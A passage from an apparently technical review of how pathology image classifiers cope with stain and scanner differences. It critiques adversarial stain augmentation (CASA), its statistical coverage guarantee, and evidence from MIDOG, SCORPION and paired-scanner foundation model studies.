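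The test hospital is a harder case because its scanner also differs from those used in training. According to Tomar and colleagues' description of the data, the three hospitals that supply the training patches shared a common scanner, and the test hospital used a different one. CASA's perturbation family contains no blur, noise or change of sharpness, yet the network handled the new scanner, as networks trained with strong HED jitter mostly did. This is direct evidence that robustness to a stain formula can carry over to a real change of laboratory and scanner, but it comes from a single test hospital.

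### The search or the size of the budget?

Hong concludes that adversarial changes beat random ones "in the same space", and bases this on the comparison with strong HED jitter. But the two methods differ in much more than how they pick a change:

| | Strong HED jitter | CASA |
|---|---|---|
| Stain matrix | Ruifrok and Johnston's, for every image | Macenko estimate from the training images |
| Dyes | Three, including DAB | Two |
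| Factor on each dye | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.013 to 1.987 |
| Amount added everywhere | −0.2 to 0.2 | None |
| Turn of the stain vectors | None | Up to 20.2 degrees |
| Choice of the change | Random | Five search steps |

CASA can change the amount of a dye about five times as much, and it changes the colors of the dyes directly. Any of these differences could account for its lead. Drawing the stain vectors and dye factors at random from CASA's own budget, rebuilding the patches in the same way, and training on those would settle the matter, but Hong doesn't report such a test. If random draws from the wide budget also reached 93 or 94%, the search would add computation without improving on a wider jitter.

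The search for loss-lowering stains uses CASA's stain parameters but scored 22.5 points lower than CASA, which shows that access to a wide range of stains is not enough when training uses the easy ones. We can infer little from this result about random draws, which would mix easy and hard stains and could score anywhere between the two methods or even above both.

*Stain Consistency Learning* is the existing random method closest to the missing control, because it draws stain matrices from a distribution of Macenko estimates. It reports better results than methods with a fixed stain matrix. However, its task is to outline cells, and nobody has compared it with CASA.

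Zhong and colleagues compared random and worst-case changes to channel statistics on street scenes. They trained networks on images from a computer game to label the road, buildings and so on, and tested them on three sets of real photographs. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area. The networks averaged 27.4% with no change to the channel statistics, 33.1% with random noise in the six statistics, and 37.4% with the worst-case step. A little over half of the gain thus came from varying the statistics at all, and the search added the rest. Borrowing the statistics of other training images gave 34.6%. So a worst-case search can work better than random changes to the same six numbers, at least if the random noise was of a sensible strength. Whether the same holds for stains is unknown.

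### Why the general worst-case methods failed

Hong takes the poor results of AdvST and of Zhong and colleagues' method as evidence that worst-case training needs a stain-specific formula "to help rather than hurt". The table is only weak evidence that training without such a formula hurts. AdvST scored 7.5 points below ordinary training, but the standard error of that difference is about 6 points.

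Another reason for doubt is that random color changes without any dye model work very well on images from these hospitals. Strong HSV jitter almost matched HED jitter in Tellez and colleagues' experiment, and Tomar and colleagues gained 23 points from general-purpose color changes with blur. Varying hue, saturation and contrast is therefore useful. If a search over such changes doesn't help at all, the problem may be the search or its settings.

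Those settings need careful tuning. Zhong and colleagues used a step size thousands of times larger for handwritten digits than for street scenes, and they warn that too large a step produces unrealistic styles and harms training. The AdvST paper uses a penalty weight of 100 for digits and 10 for photographs. Too high a weight leaves the images almost unchanged, and too low a weight may let the edits destroy the evidence for the label. Hong doesn't report the settings for either method on tissue. The six numbers in Zhong and colleagues' method are color statistics of the image itself, close to those that Reinhard's method matches, although Hong describes the method as working on "feature-level" style.

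A relative of these methods has done better on tissue. Learning to Diversify (L2D) trains a small extra network to change an image's style as much as possible while preserving its content. It seeks variety rather than the highest loss, so it isn't worst-case training in the strict sense. Tomar and colleagues included it in their comparison, with training at each Camelyon17 hospital in turn:

| Training | Without color augmentation | With color augmentation |
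|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 85.5% |
| L2D | 77.8% | 89.1% |

The gains behind this average differed widely by training hospital. Without color augmentation, L2D gained 31 points when the training slides came from one hospital and almost nothing when they came from another, where its accuracy also varied widely between runs. Still, L2D learns general-purpose style changes with no knowledge of dyes, and it helped at real hospitals, so the claim that only a stain formula can work is too strong.

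*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) supports the same conclusion. Its method learned from the training images how color and brightness vary, then trained the classifier to give the same answer before and after such changes. Here too, training did not search for the worst stain. On Camelyon17-WILDS, the method beat the best earlier methods by more than 20 points.

CASA appears to be the only published method that trains against worst-case stain colors and has a result from a real unseen hospital, so the evidence on how well this training works at unseen hospitals comes from five runs at one test hospital.

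### A budget that almost removes a dye

CASA's budget is supposed to describe realistic stains, so its limits deserve a closer look. At a factor of 0.013, a nucleus with 1.5 of hematoxylin keeps about 0.02. It then differs from bare glass by fewer than four of the 255 brightness levels, and on a real slide the scanner's noise and compression would hide it. The rebuilt patch still carries the label "tumor", though. When Tomar and colleagues erased the nuclei from test images, their network found almost no tumors, so the search may be demanding an answer from patches that hardly contain one. (The program probably works with unrounded numbers, which would let a network pick up traces too faint for any real image file.)

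Actual slides vary much less in this direction. Schoenpflug and colleagues measured hematoxylin intensity in colorectal cancer slides and found that the palest slide had 18% of the intensity of the darkest. The upper limit, about twice the normal amount, is more plausible.

The 20.2-degree turn is also doubtful, because it is larger than most of the angles that Schoenpflug and colleagues measured between the two dyes, which ranged from about 5 to 24 degrees. If the dyes are 16 degrees apart, a hematoxylin vector that turns 20 degrees toward eosin goes past it, and the nuclei come out pinker than the surrounding tissue. Ruifrok and Johnston's vectors are 39 degrees apart, but they can still just pass each other if each turns 20.2 degrees toward the other.

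The angle limit also permits colors that no dye could have. Ruifrok and Johnston's eosin absorbs almost no red light, with a red component of 0.07. Turning its color vector 20.2 degrees directly away from red makes this component about −0.28, so the dye would add red light to the image. Macenko's estimates often give eosin a larger red component, so this problem may not arise in every batch.

These strange limits result from how CASA sets them. For 1,000 training images, it measures how far each image's stain vectors deviate from the average, and by what ratio its near-maximum dye concentration differs from the average one. It then sorts the 1,000 deviations from smallest to largest and uses roughly the 997th as the limit, so a few unusual images determine the limit.

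*WILDS* (2020), which defined the benchmark, uses image patches 96 pixels wide, so a single patch may contain too few nuclei for a reliable Macenko estimate. Much of the measured "stain variation" in this dataset may be variation in tissue.

The budget is therefore closer to a hand-picked strength than it seems, because it depends on the patch size, the chosen percentile and the number of images measured. With 100,000 patches from the same hospitals, the same formula would give about the 95.5th percentile instead of the 99.7th, and the limits would probably shrink considerably.

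An unrealistic budget can still work, as strong HSV jitter does even though it turns nuclei green. Five search steps may also stop well short of the limits, and Hong doesn't report the step size or how far the search usually went. But if CASA succeeds because of extreme colors, it would be because the network stopped using color altogether, and the careful calibration would contribute little.

### What the coverage guarantee covers

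Hong attaches a statistical guarantee to the budget, which says that each stain parameter of a new center falls within its limit with at least 95% confidence. The argument uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Let n be the number of measurements, and let the gap be the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the share of the sample below a threshold and the share of the whole population below it. For independent draws from that population,

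P(gap > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Hong wants the statement to hold for both the angle and the concentration with a combined failure probability of 5%, so each may fail with probability 2.5%. Setting the right-hand side to 0.025 gives

ε = √(ln 80 / (2n))

which is 0.047 for n = 1,000. To be sure of covering the population's 95th percentile, CASA adds this correction and takes the sample's 99.7th percentile.

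The arithmetic is correct, and the guarantee holds for further patches drawn at random from the same collection. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of them lie within each limit, so at least 90% lie within both.

An image from a new hospital is not such a draw, because all 1,000 images come from three hospitals. Even for new slides from the same hospitals, the count should be closer to the number of slides, which is at most 30. A count of 30 gives a correction of 0.27.

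If each hospital counts as one sample, then n = 3 and the correction ε is 0.855. CASA would need the 180th percentile of three values, which doesn't exist, so the bound provides no guarantee. The formula yields a usable percentile only when ε is at most 0.05, which requires at least 877 independently chosen hospitals.

The inequality requires more hospitals than necessary because it controls the gap at every threshold, when only one matters. A simpler method takes the largest of n hospitals' values as the limit. The chance that all n values fall below the population's 95th percentile is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 2.5% at n = 72, so 72 hospitals would be enough for the same guarantee. With three hospitals, the largest value reaches the 95th percentile only 14% of the time.

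The three calibration hospitals also use the same scanner model, so their images contain no variation between scanner models. Schoenpflug and colleagues found that the angle between the dyes changes with the scanner as well as with the stain. Adding hospitals with the same equipment would not supply the missing variation.

Even a valid guarantee about stain parameters would not bound the number of errors unless we also knew the classifier's worst accuracy on stains within the limits. Hong does not report that accuracy, even for the training hospitals. Hong also does not report whether the test hospital's stain fell within the limits, which would directly test the explanation.

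A hospital's images can also match the training images in stain but differ in other ways. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (Hua and Zhou, 2026) compares ten training methods for detecting oral cancer. The best method, which trains a network to give consistent answers for two differently stained versions of an image, reached an AUC of 0.906 on five simulated stain centers. But when Hua and Zhou tested all the networks on images from 150 patients at other institutions, none did better than guessing. They attribute the failure to scale, because the new images covered a different field of view. Training on more stain variation does not correct for a difference in scale.

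### Worst-case training on pixels

Before CASA, worst-case training in pathology dealt with faint noise that can change each pixel separately, and its purpose was mainly security. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) showed in *Now You See It, Now You Don't* that changes too small for a pathologist to notice could reverse the output of an accurate tumor classifier. A single fixed noise pattern made it miss 85% of the tumor patches it had classified correctly. They suggested that training on such images could help a network rely on meaningful differences between tumor and healthy tissue rather than spurious ones.

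Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues tried this kind of training in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022). They trained networks to distinguish three types of kidney cancer using slides from a large public collection, then tested them on slides from a hospital in Aachen. The table gives the AUC for a convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time.

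| Training | Clean images | Weak noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| On worst-case noise | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |

The network became almost immune to the noise it had trained on, but the protection did not extend to every kind of change. One of the other attacks removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. At its strongest setting, it changed the ordinary network's answer for 56% of the images and the adversarially trained network's answer for 76%. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that the defense requires precise knowledge of the type of attack. Stain training could have the same weakness, especially since a blurrier scanner or heavier compression also removes fine detail.

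The scores on clean images matter just as much to a hospital that isn't worried about attacks. Worst-case noise training made the network slightly worse on the Aachen slides, which came from outside the training collection, and lowered the AUC on stomach cancer slides from Bern from 0.782 to 0.754. Robustness to the wrong perturbation family therefore did not help at a new hospital. The comparison with CASA fits the idea that the choice of family matters more than the use of a worst-case search, though the tasks and test hospitals differ.

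The reverse approach, improving accuracy at unseen hospitals to gain resistance to attacks, may be more promising. Tomar and colleagues' nuclear masks improved that accuracy and also made the network more resistant to pixel attacks, although the training included none.

Large pretrained networks still have this problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, found that one faint, fixed noise pattern can disrupt the features of several pathology foundation models, including models that were not used to design it. The journal version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026), extends this to more datasets and to convolutional networks. A stain formula changes all pixels of the same color in the same way, so it cannot produce such a pattern, and there is little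 reason to expect training on random or worst-case stains to protect against it.

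## The same tissue on different scanners and in different stains

Scanning the same glass slide on several machines isolates the effect of the scanner, which tests at unseen hospitals cannot separate from the effects of the dyes, the tissue preparation and the patients. The cells, the dyes and the correct diagnosis stay the same, so if a classifier gives different answers for two scans, the difference must come from how the machines recorded the slide. Researchers can count these disagreements without knowing the diagnosis.

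### What rescanning and restaining hold constant

Paired scans isolate the effect of the scanner as a whole, but not of any one part, because the lamp, lens, sensor, color software and compression all change together. The measured stain vector also changes, even though the slide is the same, because it describes how a particular lamp and sensor record a dye.

The scans also have to be aligned, because a slide sits slightly differently in each machine and pixel sizes differ. Schieb, Hadjadji and colleagues (2025) do this with *UWarp*, which matches landmarks on two scans at low magnification, refines the match at higher and higher magnification, and then fits one overall transformation with small local corrections. The median error is under 4 pixels, or less than a micrometer. They used the aligned patches to compare the outputs of a model that predicts how breast cancers respond to treatment.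 The variation in these outputs between scanners correlated strongly with the patch's tissue density, which an average over the whole slide would hide.

Isolating the effect of the stain is harder. A laboratory can wash a section and stain it again, but Ruifrok and Johnston found that repeated baths remove hematoxylin. Most studies instead cut adjacent sections from one tissue block and stain each differently. If a section is 4 micrometers thick and a nucleus is 8 micrometers across, neighboring sections pass through many of the same nuclei at different depths, and a small cell may appear in only one of them. The mismatch grows with distance, and in a series of 30 such sections, the first and last are 116 micrometers apart and have practically no cells in common. Such a series is good enough for comparing diagnoses or tissue types, but not for checking whether a detector finds the same cells.

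The PLISM dataset from Ochi and colleagues combines both designs. Each slide is a tissue microarray with small pieces of 46 human tissues. The team stained serial sections under 13 H&E conditions, imaged them with seven slide scanners as well as smartphones, and aligned the images patch by patch. Comparing two scanners within one staining condition isolates the scanner's effect, and comparing two conditions on one scanner nearly isolates the stain's. Schoenpflug and colleagues excluded the two conditions with overnight hematoxylin baths as unrealistic and still had 3,417 aligned patches in each of 77 combinations of stain and scanner. However, every combination shows the same few pieces of tissue, so PLISM varies far more in color than in patients or disease.

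### Detecting dividing cells on another scanner

In a widely cited measurement of the scanner gap, *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained a standard object detector to find dividing cells in breast cancer slides from one Dutch hospital. Each scanner had its own 50 cases, assigned at random, so the scans were not paired. Ten cases per scanner were kept for testing. Random assignment prevents a systematic difference between the groups of patients, but with so few test cases, chance differences could still be considerable.

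The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over five training runs. TUPAC is a separate public collection of breast slides from two sources.

| Trained on | Tested on Hamamatsu XR | Tested on Hamamatsu S360 | Tested on Aperio CS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu XR | 0.578 | 0.190 | 0.138 |
| Hamamatsu S360 | 0.432 | 0.721 | 0.574 |
| Aperio CS2 | 0.390 | 0.433 | 0.751 |
| TUPAC | 0.553 | 0.404 | 0.613 |

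The average score is 0.683 when the training and test scanners match and 0.359 when they differ. (The paper's abstract gives 0.325 for the second figure, but the individual scores average 0.359.) Detectors trained on one Hamamatsu scanner did badly on the other, even though the two share a manufacturer. Much of the gap comes from the detectors trained on XR images, which averaged only 0.164 on the other two scanners, while those trained on S360 images averaged 0.503.

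The paper doesn't mention any color augmentation, so these scores may come from a detector trained without recolored images. They show how large the problem can be, but not how much of it would remain after stain augmentation. F1 also depends on the score threshold above which the detector counts a candidate. If a new scanner lowers all the candidates' scores, F1 drops even when the detector still ranks real dividing cells above the rest.

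Aubreville also trained a second network to recognize the scanner from the detector's last internal features, and its error was below 9%. But how recognizable a scanner was turned out to be almost unrelated to how well the detector worked on its images (correlation 0.039). Wang and colleagues' results with HED jitter were consistent with this.

### The MIDOG 2021 challenge

These 200 cases were the training set for MIDOG 2021, a public competition described in *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022). Scanners A, B and C are the XR, S360 and CS2 from the table above. Scanner D, the Aperio GT 450, supplied 50 unlabeled training cases. The final test used 80 new cases from the same hospital, 20 from each of four scanners: A, D, and two models that supplied no training images (E and F). Teams submitted finished programs without knowing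 which scanners the test would include, and the organizers ran the programs on the hidden images.

Because every slide came from one hospital's laboratory, scanner differences are larger than staining differences here. Each scanner was again used on different cases, so the data is not paired.

The table lists the four best entries, the organizers' two detectors and one entry that used random stain augmentation.

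| Entry | Treatment of color | All scanners | A (labeled in training) | D (unlabeled in training) | E (unseen) | F (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical | Fourier mixing between images; color and brightness changes | 0.748 | 0.793 | 0.728 | 0.781 | 0.634 |
| TIA Centre | Vahadane normalization; color, brightness and contrast changes | 0.747 | 0.837 | 0.677 | 0.808 | 0.667 |
| Tribvn Healthcare | Generative recoloring | 0.736 | 0.848 | 0.631 | 0.795 | 0.557 |
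| CGV | Generative recoloring | 0.724 | 0.829 | 0.643 | 0.675 | 0.557 |
| Organizers' reference | Domain-adversarial training; brightness and contrast changes | 0.718 | 0.791 | 0.708 | 0.718 | 0.593 |
| No.0 | Stain augmentation; domain-adversarial training | 0.701 | 0.826 | 0.698 | 0.757 | 0.632 |
| Organizers' baseline | Brightness and contrast changes | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.700 | 0.657 | 0.606 |

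The winning team's Fourier method transfers the slowly varying part of one training image, which carries most of its color, to another without changing the other's fine structure. It needs no stain matrix. The runner-up, which used a dye model to normalize the slides, scored 0.001 lower.

Random stain augmentation did less well. The three teams that used it scored 0.701, 0.696 and 0.676, about the same as or below a baseline that varied only brightness and contrast. This is weak evidence against the method, since the entries also differed in network design, sampling and much else. The top three teams all trained on outlines of the dividing cells as well as their positions, but Aubreville and colleagues could not tell whether this helped with new scanners or just with the task in general. They saw no other clear winning strategy.

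A detector trained on a few real scanners evidently does not have to perform badly on a new one. The baseline averaged 0.63 on the two unseen scanners, far above the 0.36 in the earlier experiment, although its color augmentation was minimal. It was trained on three labeled scanners instead of one, and on about three times as many cases. Either difference could explain the improvement, and so could the choice of test scanners.

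The unseen scanners were not always the hard ones. Several teams did almost as well on scanner E as on scanner A, and many did worse on scanner D, even though they had been allowed to use its unlabeled images. Aubreville and colleagues blame D's low contrast, and suggest that image quality on D and F may make dividing cells harder for people to recognize too. If so, recoloring images during training could not fully close the gap. They also suspect that, for some entries, D's unfamiliar colors shifted the detector's scores up or down, which would be another case of the threshold problem.

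With 20 cases per scanner, the scores for individual scanners are imprecise. The winner's 95% interval on scanner F runs from 0.583 to 0.732, and two other entries' reported scores on that scanner fall outside their own intervals. The overall intervals for the winner (0.704 to 0.781) and the baseline (0.639 to 0.745) also overlap.

### Agreement between scans of the same region

In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) most directly test whether color augmentation helps when only the scanner changes. They scanned 48 H&E slides on five machines, aligned the scans and cut ten 800-micrometer-wide regions from each slide, which gave 480 regions and 2,400 images.

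Pairing matters even for describing how the scanners differ. When the team plotted the average and spread of each color channel for all the images, the five scanners overlapped heavily. When they compared each image with the reference scanner's image of the same region, most of the scanners separated clearly. Differences between pieces of tissue had hidden the differences between scanners. Methods that measure "stain variation" from unpaired patches, such as the calibration in CASA, have the same problem.

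The team then trained networks to outline cancer and the connective tissue around it, using images from a separate collection scanned on two of the five machines. To measure agreement, they ran a network on scans of the same region from two scanners and computed the Dice overlap between its two outlines. The table gives the average over the ten scanner pairs, the score for the worst pair, and the Dice overlap with human annotations on the separate collection. All figures are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

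| Training | Average agreement | Worst pair | Accuracy, validation images | Accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No color augmentation | 84.9 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 80.0 |
| Color jitter | 86.8 | 78.7 | 68.9 | 80.5 |
| RandStainNA | 88.5 | 81.9 | 68.8 | 80.6 |
| Fourier style transfer | 88.1 | 82.0 | 68.4 | 80.3 |
| Color jitter + consistency loss | 89.6 | 83.9 | 69.5 | 81.3 |
| RandStainNA + consistency loss | 90.2 | 84.9 | 69.5 | 81.8 |
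| Fourier style transfer + consistency loss | 90.3 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 82.1 |

Color augmentation made the outlines from different scanners more alike, most of all for the pair that had differed most. The accuracy figures hardly show this improvement because they were measured on images from the two familiar scanners, so a developer who looked only at them would have seen almost no reason to use augmentation.

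The consistency loss, which Ryu and colleagues call SimCons, uses no paired scans. During training, the network F receives each image x and a recolored copy SA(x), and the total loss is

L = L_supervised(F(x), y) + λ · L_consistency(F(x), F(SA(x)))

The first term compares the prediction with the correct outline y, and the second compares the two predictions with each other. Ordinary augmentation trains the model to predict the correct outline on the recolored copy, whereas the second term trains it to match its prediction on the original, even where that prediction is wrong.

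Agreement between scanners is meaningful only alongside accuracy, because a network can also satisfy the second term by giving the same answer for every input. As the team raised λ, agreement kept improving, but accuracy improved only until λ reached about 0.3 and then fell.

In these results, robustness to artificial color changes partly carried over to real ones. The networks learned to give stable answers for images recolored by a program, and they also became more stable across real scanners, three of which had supplied no training images. Without color augmentation, the networks fell 15.1 points short of perfect agreement, which would be 100. RandStainNA removed about a quarter of that shortfall, and the best combination removed a little over a third.

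Some of the remaining disagreement may not come from color. The scanners also differ in sharpness, and small errors in aligning the scans shift the outlines. All the networks, including those without color augmentation, had trained with random blur and noise, but probably not with each scanner's particular blur. SCORPION has no repeat scans from the same machine, so it can't show how much disagreement comes from rescanning alone.

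### Did the dye model matter?

RandStainNA was designed for stained tissue, while Fourier style transfer comes from general computer vision, but they perform almost equally well. RandStainNA is 0.4 points ahead without the consistency loss and 0.1 points behind with it, and neither difference is much larger than chance variation between runs. So improving agreement between scanners does not require a stain-specific method.

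RandStainNA barely uses the Beer-Lambert formula, so this result does not show that the formula fails. Only one of RandStainNA's three color spaces relates to dyes. Ryu and colleagues did not test HED jitter, random stain matrices or worst-case stain training, and nobody appears to have tested worst-case stain training on paired scans.

The two leading methods both take their colors from real slides. RandStainNA draws from statistics of the training images, and the Fourier method takes colors directly from another training image. Color jitter uses preset ranges and came last of the three, though only by 0.6 to 0.7 points once the consistency loss was added. The training images came from more than 3,000 slides and two scanners, so their colors varied a good deal. This variation may explain why RandStainNA did well here but barely helped in Tomar and colleagues' experiment, where all the training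 slides came from one hospital.

The Fourier method won MIDOG and tied for the lead on SCORPION, and a related method worked at the unseen Camelyon17 hospital. The SCORPION version transfers only the slowly varying part of the image, so it mostly changes color and contrast. Its success suggests that a flexible way of changing color can replace a dye formula, but it doesn't show that changes in sharpness are needed.

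### Differences that are not about stain

Paired scans can also reveal failures that have little to do with dye. Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset*, scanned 44 samples of dog skin cancer on five machines and measured color, sharpness and contrast separately. One of the two Hamamatsu models produced much redder images than the other. Sharpness was similar on all five scanners, from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 means no noticeable blur. Contrast was between 0.71 and 0.81 on four scanners but only 0.53 on the Aperio GT 450, the model whose low contrast caused problems in MIDOG.

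Wilm and colleagues then trained one network per scanner to separate tumor, other tissue and background, randomly changing the lighting and contrast of the training images. They scored each network by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. The networks scored between 0.82 and 0.86 on images from the scanner they were trained on. The network trained on the Aperio CS2 lost at most 0.08 on another scanner, but the one trained on the 3DHISTECH P1000 lost up to 0.38.

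The P1000 network had apparently learned that background means perfectly white pixels, and on the other scanners it classified much of the background as tissue. To save time, the P1000 detects the tissue and sets everything outside a box around it to pure white, while other scanners record the dust and uneven light on the bare glass. The P1000's colors were probably not the cause, since its image statistics resembled those of the CS2.

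Changing the amounts or colors of the two dyes, as CASA does, cannot correct this error, because a pixel without dye stays white however the dyes change. HED jitter can tint bare glass, which might have helped here by accident, but neither method simulates dust.

The low contrast of the GT 450 did little harm in this task, where the network trained and tested on that scanner scored 0.82. The networks received images at 4 micrometers per pixel, so a nucleus was about two pixels wide. Differences in contrast or sharpness inside a nucleus are barely visible at that scale, but a detector of dividing cells depends on them. A scanner difference that is harmless for outlining a tumor can therefore be a serious problem for counting cells within it.

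*Mind the Gap* (Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues, 2022) asks whether paired scans can remove the scanner's influence before a network learns any task. In pretraining, the network received three scans of each patch from different machines. For each pair of scans, the loss was

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between feature i on one scanner and feature j on the other. The first term rewards features that respond alike on both scanners. The second discourages features from duplicating one another, so the network cannot succeed by making them all identical.

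As intended, the pretraining made the features from different scanners more alike, even for two scanners it had not used, but the tumor outlines barely improved. Averaged over the five scanners, intersection over union rose from 0.80 to 0.81 when the labeled training images came from one scanner, and from 0.81 to 0.83 when they came from three. One possible reason is that the U-Net's direct connections bypass the layer that the pretraining aligned.

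Every network, with or without pretraining, did worst or joint worst on the CS2, underestimating the tumor area on its scans. That scanner supplied training images in every experiment, so this result is harder to explain by a mismatch between training and test images. Wilm and colleagues suspect that other scanners' images are easier to interpret, perhaps because their colors separate the two dyes better or because they have better contrast or sharpness. If so, differences in image quality account for part of the apparent failure to generalize.

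### Stable rankings and shifting scores

Two studies from 2026 apply the same idea to pathology foundation models, large networks that learn from many slides without task labels and then supply features to a small classifier. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners. Two of the scanners were the same model, a control that SCORPION lacked. The team resized all images to the same pixel size and compared 14 feature extractors, 13 of them made for pathology.

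First, they averaged each model's features over a whole slide and searched another scanner's images for the most similar slide. When both scanners were the same model, this was nearly always the same physical slide. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, the search found the right slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5's features and only 25.8% with Phikon-v2's. Rescanning alone therefore does almost no harm, and the losses come from differences between scanner models.

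Similar features alone don't show that a network is robust. A network trained on ordinary photographs gave the most similar features for two scans of one slide, but it also gave similar features for different slides and was poor at matching scans of the same slide. The trivial answers in SCORPION present the same problem.

The team then trained small classifiers on a public American collection to predict tumor grade and three protein markers, and tested them on all five sets of scans. The AUC was mostly similar across scanners, although grading was often worse on one of the Grundium machines. The classifiers' yes-or-no answers were less stable. Thiringer and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all five scans of every slide get the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the model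 and the task.

Both findings can hold because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. When the team plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against its probability on another, the points for most pairs of scanners followed a curve that departed from the diagonal, but the points for the two machines of the same model lay almost on it. A hospital that uses a fixed cutoff would therefore call more or fewer tumors high-grade after replacing its scanner. The hospital might be able to correct this systematic shift without new diagnoses by scanning a few hundred old slides on the new machine, estimating the curve, and adjusting the scores.

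Larger and newer models were not more robust. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which were also trained on captioned images, were among the most robust, though not the most accurate. Thiringer and colleagues deliberately used no stain normalization and tested no augmentation for the small classifiers, so their results show the problem but not how much recoloring would reduce it. Others have started to train on paired scans instead. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) does this while training the classifier, whereas *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) adjust the foundation models themselves.

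### Thirty laboratories and three scanners

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, varied both the stain and the scanner. Their subject was sarcomas, rare cancers of soft tissue and bone, and tumors that resemble them, 14 types in all. They built several collections, each suited to a different comparison:

- For the scanner alone, they took eight cases of each type, all stained at the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in England, and scanned each slide on three machines.
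- For stain and scanner together, they cut 30 serial sections from one case of each type, sent them to 30 British hospital laboratories for routine staining, and scanned the results on the same three machines.
- For a realistic test, they used 813 archive slides from different patients, stained in more than 70 hospitals but all scanned on one type of machine.

In the scanner experiment, each classifier had three versions, trained on scans of the same tissue from three different scanners. The versions were all tested on slides scanned with an Aperio machine. Overall, those trained on Aperio scans did best. Classifiers using the foundation models CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM were noticeably less accurate when trained on scans from another scanner, while those using TITAN and UNI-v2 did about as well.

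Every model did worse on the realistic test. Averaged over the 14 tumor types, accuracy fell from 93% on the home hospital's slides to 87% with TITAN, and from 82% to 47% with an ordinary network that had no pathology pretraining. The scanner type was the same, so it cannot explain the drop. Differences in staining could explain it, but so could differences in tissue preparation or in the patients, especially if other hospitals had sent the orthopedic center their more difficult cases. Adding 121 slides from other laboratories to the training set significantly improved four of the seven models. Where such slides exist, adding them is a simple alternative to artificial recoloring, although Chai and colleagues did not compare the two.

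They also plotted the features of the restained sections for UNI-v2 and TITAN. The sections grouped by tumor type rather than by staining laboratory, which they take as a sign that both models resist stain variation. However, each tumor type in that collection came from a single patient, so the models may have recognized 14 particular pieces of tissue, which is much easier than recognizing 14 diseases in new patients.

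Chai and colleagues estimated stain vectors from the restained sections with Vahadane's method and found that the vectors grouped mainly by scanner rather than by laboratory. In these estimates, a good part of the change from one scanner to another therefore appears as a change of stain. Varying the stain vectors in training could plausibly help with new scanners for this reason, even though the formula doesn't model the lens or sensor.

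Schoenpflug and colleagues found a different result with PLISM, where the angle between the two dyes' vectors depended more on the staining protocol than on the scanner. But the studies measured different things. If a scanner shifts both vectors together, the vectors change while the angle between them stays the same. PLISM also varies the staining on purpose, whereas the 30 British laboratories were all trying to produce a normal routine slide, so the scanner accounts for a larger share of the variation among their slides.

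## Simulated stain changes as a test of finished models

A formula that recolors slides for training can also test a classifier after training. The tester runs the classifier on slides with known diagnoses and on recolored copies, then compares the results. Both versions come from the same scan, so any change in the results comes from the recoloring. The tester doesn't need to know how the developer trained the classifier, so the method also works on commercial products.

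Many laboratories now train only a small classifier on a frozen foundation model. Schoenpflug and colleagues point out that stain augmentation has less influence here, because the foundation model's response to color is already fixed. Laboratories can still measure that response.

### Earlier stress tests

Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, tested a finished prostate cancer model on six sets of 120,000 patches. They added blur, compression, dust, stray cells and other disturbances one at a time. For stain, they used Macenko's method to match every patch to the stain of each of nine real slides, some well stained and some badly. The stains that looked poor to a pathologist substantially reduced the model's performance. Blur also reduced performance, and at a level that pathologists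 still found tolerable, the model missed 5% of the tumor patches.

The stain result is hard to apply to routine use. The model is designed for slides normalized to one reference stain, and the test replaced that reference with a different one. It therefore shows the effect of normalizing slides to the wrong stain, not the effect of giving the model a differently stained slide. The test also included only patches that the model had initially classified correctly, so the scores could not rise.

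In the same study, the team scanned 51 of the slides on three machines. After Macenko's method had given all the patches the same stain, the model's features still grouped them by scanner, which shows that recoloring leaves some scanner differences in place.

The simplest stain tests multiply the amount of each dye by a fixed factor. *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* reports such a test on a network that outlines tissue in gastrointestinal cancer. Changing hematoxylin by 10% lowered the Dice overlap from 0.847 to 0.823, and changing eosin by 15% lowered it to 0.812. The paper describes this as strong robustness, but these stain changes are no larger than the drift that Dunn and colleagues measured in individual staining machines.

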